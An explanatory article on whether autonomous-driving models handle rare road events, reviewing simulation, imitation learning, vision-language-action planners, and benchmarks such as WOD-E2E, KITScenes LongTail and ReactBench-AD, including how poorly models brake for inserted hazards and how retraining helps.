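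The objection is weaker if engineers supply the parts of a scene instead of whole scenes. With 50 kinds of road user, 50 things they might chase and 20 objects they might carry, a program can produce 50,000 combinations. One of them would be the woman in the wheelchair chasing the duck with a broom, even if nobody had imagined that scene. But someone would still have to think of including chasing, and many of the other combinations would be absurd.

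Dashcam video from other people's cars could also supply rare events. If the Waymo World Model can turn these clips into realistic simulations, engineers can use events that they would not have imagined and their fleet would not have encountered. People mostly share dramatic clips, so the collection would be a poor guide to how often events happen, but that bias may help engineers find new kinds of event.

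A simulator is also limited by what its designers think to model and check. A simulation could miss KitKat's death if they didn't represent the space under the car, or if they counted only collisions with the front bumper. In either case, simulating a million more pickups wouldn't reveal the problem.

### What would show that practice carries over

Developers can reply, much as Google did in 2015, that a car doesn't need to practise every event, since varied scenes may teach it general behaviour such as slowing down near erratic movement. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but argues that a car must also detect surprises.

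In world B, the reply is correct only if the lessons apply to many other hazards. The engineers there met 995 of the 100,000 hazards. To halve the hazard rate, each fix would have to prepare the car for about 50 kinds of hazard, including the one that prompted it. That seems plausible for a lesson like "brake for anything solid in the lane" but much less so for "wait if someone is crouching by the wheel".

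A good experiment would keep whole types of event out of training. Researchers could train one copy of a planner on ordinary driving, another on 10 types of odd event and a third on 40, with the same total amount of training for each. They would then test every copy on types left out of all the training, preferably chosen by people outside the company. If the copies with more varied training fail less often on those types, the planner has learned something general.

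The researchers would also have to measure progress in ordinary traffic, because a planner that had only learned to brake more often would hit fewer things in every test. They would need about 900 independent runs per planner to reliably tell a 15% failure rate from a 20% one, and repeated runs of the same type of event are not fully independent.

As a second check, a company could use its fleet logs to compare how often its cars fail in events that are the first of their kind with how often they fail in familiar ones. If the two rates were similar, a Good–Turing estimate of 30% would be much less worrying.

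SemanticPlan can't provide this evidence yet, because all its planners trained only on ordinary driving. Researchers could train planners on 40 of its event types and test them on the remaining ten or so, but those would be a small sample of the rare events on real roads.

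## Do learned driving models cope with situations missing from their training?

An end-to-end model plans a path from sensor data without separate software for perception, prediction and planning. Its developers don't write driving rules, so its behavior in a strange scene depends on what it learned from other scenes, most of which come from recordings of ordinary driving.

### Learning by imitation

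During training, the model receives the camera images, recent speeds and navigation instruction from one moment of a recorded drive. It plans a path, usually as a list of positions for the next few seconds. The training software then adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the path the driver actually took. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, write the goal as

maximise the average of log π(A | o, ℓ)

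Here o is what the car recorded, ℓ is the navigation instruction, A is the driver's path, and π is the probability the model assigns to that path. The average covers every moment in the recordings.

Rare moments have little influence on an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is trained to minimise the average distance between planned and recorded positions, and that 1 moment in 100,000 shows emergency braking. A model that never brakes hard might be 10 metres too far forward in each of those moments, but this adds only 0.1 millimetres to its average error. Copying ordinary lane keeping a millimetre more closely would reduce the average error by ten times that amount.

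Driving recordings contain little emergency braking because good drivers slow down early enough to avoid it. Driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*).

Waiting is more common, but mostly at red lights and in queues. A recording shows that the driver waited, but not why. The model may link the waiting to a red light, to brake lights ahead or to the car already standing still. The last link works well in ordinary traffic, where a car usually keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago, but it would be a poor guide to when a duck chase is over.

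A model trained to imitate human drivers can also make a small error that puts the car somewhere those drivers never were, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that, in the worst case, the resulting errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

### What language adds

A vision-language-action model starts from a network that has already learned to connect images and text, largely from the web. Developers then train it to output a driving path, often after it writes a short analysis of the scene. They hope it has already learned from the web that ducks run away and that people run after them, even if no driver ever recorded such a chase. World-action models are trained similarly but start from a video generator, which has learned how scenes tend to change from one second to the next.

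The written reasoning doesn't necessarily control the car's path. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, one part of the network processes the images and writes the reasoning. A second part plans the path using both the reasoning and the processed images, so it can plan mostly from the images.

Gao and colleagues tried to tighten the connection by using two models in their system, SteerVLA. One analyses the scene and writes a detailed instruction, such as "brake quickly and move slightly right". The other receives the instruction without the analysis and turns it into a path. In the CARLA driving simulator, SteerVLA scored 4.77 points higher than the best earlier method overall and 8.04 points higher on 11 rare types of scene, such as an accident blocking the lane. The testing was closed-loop, but CARLA's images are computer graphics, and types of scene that are rare on real roads may still appear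 in the simulator's training data.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

Ordinary recordings also make poor tests, since a model can do well on them by continuing straight ahead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides 4,021 clips of rare scenes that Waymo's fleet recorded with eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each come to about 22 hours, and *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives 22 hours for the dataset.

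To find the clips, Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's driving logs with written rules and a language model. In a trial on about 6.4 million miles of driving, this search picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or roughly 0.03% of the total distance.

All the rare scenes together account for about 1 mile in 3,000, or about four miles a year for someone who drives 12,000. Any particular kind of scene is much rarer.

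The dataset has 11 clusters of scenes: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, foreign object debris, special vehicles, spotlight and others. The debris cluster includes animals, furniture, broken glass, flooded roads and fires. For the spotlight cluster, staff used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects.

Most of the rules rely on labels from Waymo's own software, such as detected objects and their tracks, so the search, like any fleet log, can miss situations that the software failed to label correctly.

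### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Several paths may be acceptable in an unusual scene, so comparing a model's plan with only the path the driver took can be misleading. Waymo's raters instead chose three possible five-second paths for each scene and scored them from 0 to 10. They took off 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficient driving.

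The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with these three paths after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds. For each path, the score is

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' score for the path, and m is the model's distance from it divided by an allowed distance. The software calculates this ratio separately along the path and sideways, and uses the larger. For a car that starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the allowed distances are 4 metres along the path and 1 metre sideways after 3 seconds, rising to 7.2 and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. For lower starting speeds they shrink, to as little as half these values.

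Suppose the raters gave a path 10 points, and the model's plan is 5 metres too far along it after 3 seconds. Then m is 1.25 and the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6. If the same plan is 7 metres too far along after 5 seconds, it is within the allowed distance and scores 10. The software uses the best-scoring of the three paths at each time and averages the two scores, which here gives 7.8. It raises any final score below 4 to 4.

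These rules make the score a weak test of emergency stops. If the best path stops 2 metres short of a dog, a plan that goes 3 metres further hits the dog and still gets full marks. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that runs someone over can also score the same as one that takes a wrong turning.

Among the methods that Xu and colleagues describe, a vision-language-action model called Poutine had the highest Rater Feedback Score, 7.99, and five others scored between 7.54 and 7.78. Poutine's developers had also used this score as a training reward, which may explain part of its lead. These results are from 2025, and later entries may have scored higher.

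The raters' judgements seem sound. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports tests of the rated paths in a simulator where other road users could react. The raters' favourite path also did best in the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path closest to the driver's own.

However, the simulator followed paths that people had already rated, not a model's own series of plans. The benchmark itself is open-loop, so it can't show whether the model would correct a bad plan a tenth of a second later, or whether a small error would grow. Xu and colleagues chose this method because simulating realistic sensor data would have taken too much computing power.

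### Do models follow their own reasoning?

Wagner and colleagues released KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 rare driving scenes, in March 2026 and have since tested newer models on it. The scenes were recorded over two years and include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A model's plan gets 10 points if it resembles an expert's path, 7 if the speed is wrong, 4 if it ignores the navigation instruction, 1 if it leaves the road and 0 if it crashes. Plans that score 4 or more can lose up to 2 points for jerky or winding driving.

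Three end-to-end models that don't reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52. The table shows the four driving models that reason in words. Its third column gives the share of scenes in which the planned path matched every steering and speed change in the model's written reasoning.

| Model | Score | Path matched the reasoning | Score if the path follows the stated actions | Score without reasoning |
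| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 4.69 | 5.10 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. This is true of three of the four, though AutoVLA beat only one of the models that don't reason. The reasoning may not be the cause. When the researchers removed it, three of the four scores rose slightly and OneVL's fell slightly. When they made the Alpamayo models' text so random that it became nonsense, the planned paths got only moderately worse. The Alpamayo models may instead do better because NVIDIA trained them on so much driving, about 80,000 hours for version 1.5 and 115,000 for version 2.

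Learning to reason may still help a model that doesn't write out its reasoning while driving. Huang and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same rare scenes, and gave some copies extra training on written reasoning about where things were, why the driver acted as he did, and what other actions might have led to. The planning score, out of 100, rose from 64.98 without this extra training to 73.09 with all three kinds, even though none of these copies wrote out any reasoning during the test.

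Huang and colleagues trained another version to write its reasoning before planning. It scored 70.23, slightly below the 70.91 of the matching version that planned directly, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. A car at 25 mph travels about 19 metres in 1.7 seconds, so writing out the reasoning would take too long when a child runs into the road. It could still be fast enough for deciding whether to go around a blocked lane.

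### Can investigators trust the stated reasons?

Wagner and colleagues also tested six more general models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. For eight of the ten reasoning models, a simple calculation from the model's stated actions produced a better path than the model's own. The researchers describe these models as good planners with a bad decoder, and argue that their written reasoning is a more trustworthy record than people assume. For the two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the test, the planned path was usually better than the stated actions.

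The model's stated reasoning can therefore contain a good plan, but it is poor evidence of why the car moved as it did. Suppose a car logs "a person is crouching at the wheel, so I will wait" and drives off two seconds later. The text shows that some part of the model detected the danger, but it doesn't explain why the car drove off. A company that published only the text would give a false impression of how the car drives.

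If a developer made the car slow down whenever the text and path disagreed, a car using Alpamayo 2 would slow down most of the time, because the two disagreed on at least one action in 86% of the scenes. SteerVLA trains one model to follow another's instructions, which is more promising, but those instructions have to be right.

### Putting a hazard in the car's path

*ReactBench-AD* tests whether a model brakes for something directly in front of it, a much simpler skill than interpreting a crouching stranger. Researchers at the University of Limerick and the car-parts maker Valeo published it in November 2026. They started with 3,228 real scenes from the public dataset NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's recordings, with the car driving at 5 to 40 km/h.

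They knew from each recording where the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds later. At one of those points they inserted a computer-generated standing pedestrian, a stationary car or a pedestrian walking across at 1.4 m/s. Their software drew the object at the right size and with a shadow in each camera view and in the preceding images, and hid any part that was behind something else. Everything else in the images stayed the same, so any difference between a model's plans for the original and edited scenes came from the inserted object.

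The benchmark uses three main measures:

- P is the percentage of plans that keep the car on the road and avoid any collision that would be its fault. For NVIDIA's scenes, which have no map, P covers only collisions. ΔP is P for the plans made with the object visible, minus P for the plans made without it. The researchers check both sets of plans against the object, so a model gets no credit for a path that would have missed it anyway.
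- CS is the average speed at which the car hits something. ΔCS is how much that speed changes when the object is visible, for scenes in which both plans end in a collision.
- The trajectory invariance rate is the percentage of scenes in which the two plans differ by less than a set average distance, such as 5 centimetres. A high rate means that the model often barely reacts.

For example, with a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead in the NAVSIM scenes, 5.11% of the plans Alpamayo 1.5 had made without seeing the pedestrian would have been safe by luck. When the model could see the pedestrian, 22.74% of its plans were safe, so ΔP was 17.63 percentage points. The table lists ΔP for all six models with the same 2 seconds of warning.

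| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.71 | +17.63 | +28.81 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.36 | +12.33 | +22.43 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.90 | +0.96 | +3.26 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.40 | +0.40 | +1.89 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.09 | +2.08 | +5.61 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.22 | +0.71 | +2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | +35.12 | +35.69 | +25.65 |
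| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | +34.07 | +15.89 | +25.17 |

These are poor results for an easy manoeuvre. A car travelling at a steady 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, could stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in 2 seconds by braking at about 2.8 m/s², far more gently than in an emergency stop. Yet 62% of the plans were unsafe even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian in NVIDIA's scenes. The other four models reduced their collision speed by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian, 35% of AutoVLA's pairs of plans differed by less than 5 centimetres.

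An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images, which is evidence against the objection that the models recognised the inserted people as fakes. The researchers also used real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead to test the three models that use only a single front image. They changed only the car's reported speed, so that the car seemed to be approaching the vehicle. None of the three made a safe plan with a second or less of warning, and with 2 seconds only 23% to 29% of their plans were safe.

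After the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the Alpamayo models usually generated text that identified the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but their paths didn't slow the vehicle enough. When the researchers replaced the text with an order to stop immediately, Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate fell by 7 to 15 percentage points, but it still collided in over half the scenes. Alpamayo 2's rate changed by at most 2.6 points. The models were worse at recognising that the inserted car was stationary. Their text mentioned this in only a third of cases for version 1.5 and a quarter for version 2.

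Training for ordinary driving may make this worse. Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its ΔP for a stationary car, at speeds below 20 km/h, fell from 10.39 to 3.29. SimWAM also reacted less after its last stage of training. If hardly any recordings reward emergency braking, developers can train a reaction away without noticing, because their usual benchmark keeps improving.

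### Teaching a model to brake

The researchers then tried to teach ReCogDrive the missing response. One option was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several plans for a scene and training favours those that score best. This can't reinforce a plan the model never produces. In a trial, the model produced 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and only 1.3% of these sets contained a safe plan that the training would have reinforced.

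They therefore calculated what the model should have done. Each target path follows the driver's route but slows at a constant rate a to stop 1 metre before the object:

a = v²/(2d), up to a maximum of 8 m/s²

Here v is the car's speed, d is the distance to the stopping point and a is the deceleration. After t seconds, the car should have travelled vt − at²/2. If a car driving at 10 m/s is to stop one metre short of a pedestrian 16 metres ahead, d is 15 metres and a is about 3.3 m/s². The target positions are then 8.3 metres ahead after one second, 13.3 after two and 15 after three, when the car stops.

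The resulting training set, ReactTrain, has 11,742 edited scenes with these targets. It has as many with the object placed about 4 metres to the side, where the correct plan is to drive on as recorded, so that the model doesn't learn to brake at any sign of editing. The researchers mixed in an equal number of unedited scenes and retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, leaving the part that interprets the image unchanged.

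The table compares the model before and after this training. Each figure averages over all four warning times.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and cars like those in ReactTrain | ΔP | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| | ΔCS | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| Animals, absent from ReactTrain | ΔP | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| | ΔCS | −0.2 km/h | −8.7 km/h |
| Real stationary vehicles | P | 6.8% | 54.2% |
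| | CS | 21.4 km/h | 14.3 km/h |
| Ordinary driving | Score out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

ReactTrain contains no animals, but the model learned to brake for them about two-thirds as well as for people and cars. This is the best evidence here that a model can apply what it learned to something missing from its training. Since the researchers changed only the part that produces the path, the unchanged part must already have supplied enough information to tell that the way was blocked.

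The result for real vehicles is better than it looks. Every vehicle in that test was at least 5 metres away, and at that distance a car half a second from hitting it can't stop in time by braking at 8 m/s². This made a quarter of the tests impossible to pass by braking, so the highest possible score was about 75%.

These tests cover a narrow kind of surprise, however. The animals were a camel, a horse, a cow, a roe deer and a sheep, all standing still and at least 0.9 metres tall. The result doesn't show that the model would brake for a duck, which is smaller, or a kitten on a dark road, which is harder to detect. The researchers also retrained only one model, and their tests were open-loop, meaning they scored single plans. A real car makes new plans several times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer, so some of the models may do better on a road than they did in these tests.

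Retraining may also make the model brake needlessly. In the original scenes, the retrained model planned to cover at least 20% less distance than before in 0.9% of cases, and it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². A 0.9% rate is low for a research test but could be too high for a taxi that plans continuously. Only a long closed-loop test would show how often passengers would feel the braking.

### More scenes, more reasoning or better responses?

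Developers could respond to these results by collecting or generating more scenes, which is the purpose of the Waymo World Model and SemanticPlan. Well-chosen scenes seem to help more than extra hours of ordinary driving. Alpamayo 2 had about 35,000 more hours of training than Alpamayo 1.5 but reacted less to standing pedestrians, while ReCogDrive's large improvement came from edits to fewer than 2,000 original scenes. Variety within a type of scene may matter too. When Huang and colleagues limited construction zones to 20% of their training clips, the planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, although this also left the model with less training data overall.

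Supporters of reasoning reply that no training set will contain every scene, so a model has to work out what a new scene means. The improvements in SteerVLA and nuReasoning support this view, as does the finding by Wagner and colleagues that the actions a model states are often better than the ones it plans. The weak point is getting the car to act on the reasoning. Even a correct description of a scene doesn't make the car safer if it doesn't affect how the car drives.

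*ReactBench-AD* proposes a third approach, which is to train each type of response directly. It argues that scenes are endless, but the responses they call for, such as emergency braking, are far fewer. This is relevant to Koopman's heavy-tail argument because one trained response can cover thousands of kinds of hazard. ReactTrain is itself a set of generated scenes, so the proposal is mainly a way of choosing which data to make, rather than an alternative to collecting data.

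Training a response works best when the signal for it is easy to detect, such as a solid object in the lane. In KitKat's case the right response was to wait, but Meg Brigman had stepped out of the car's path, and ReactTrain's harmless examples train a model to drive on when someone is standing to the side. In scenes like that, a car probably needs to use reasoning to choose among trained responses that it can already carry out reliably.

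### Waymo's combination

Waymo described a design along these lines in December 2025, in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*. One part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini and its own driving data, handles scenes that are rare or hard to interpret. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be free of obstacles, but the vision-language model can indicate that the car should keep away.

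Both parts feed a further network that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Unlike a pure end-to-end model, this model produces a list of objects and their positions, so separate software on the car can check a planned path against that list before the car follows it. The car can therefore brake quickly without waiting for written reasoning. Waymo uses large versions of the model to train smaller, faster ones for its cars, and tests them in simulation.

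The results from WOD-E2E, KITScenes LongTail, nuReasoning and *ReactBench-AD* are based on single plans for recorded or edited scenes, and SteerVLA's main gains were measured in a simulator. None of these results shows that language, reasoning or reaction training helped a car carrying passengers handle a rare event.

Waymo's evidence from public roads is much stronger, but it covers the whole service, including lidar, path checks, remote staff and software that predates the new design. The service's low injury rate therefore can't show how much any one part contributes. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a comparison of its cars with and without the vision-language model, in rare scenes or ordinary traffic.
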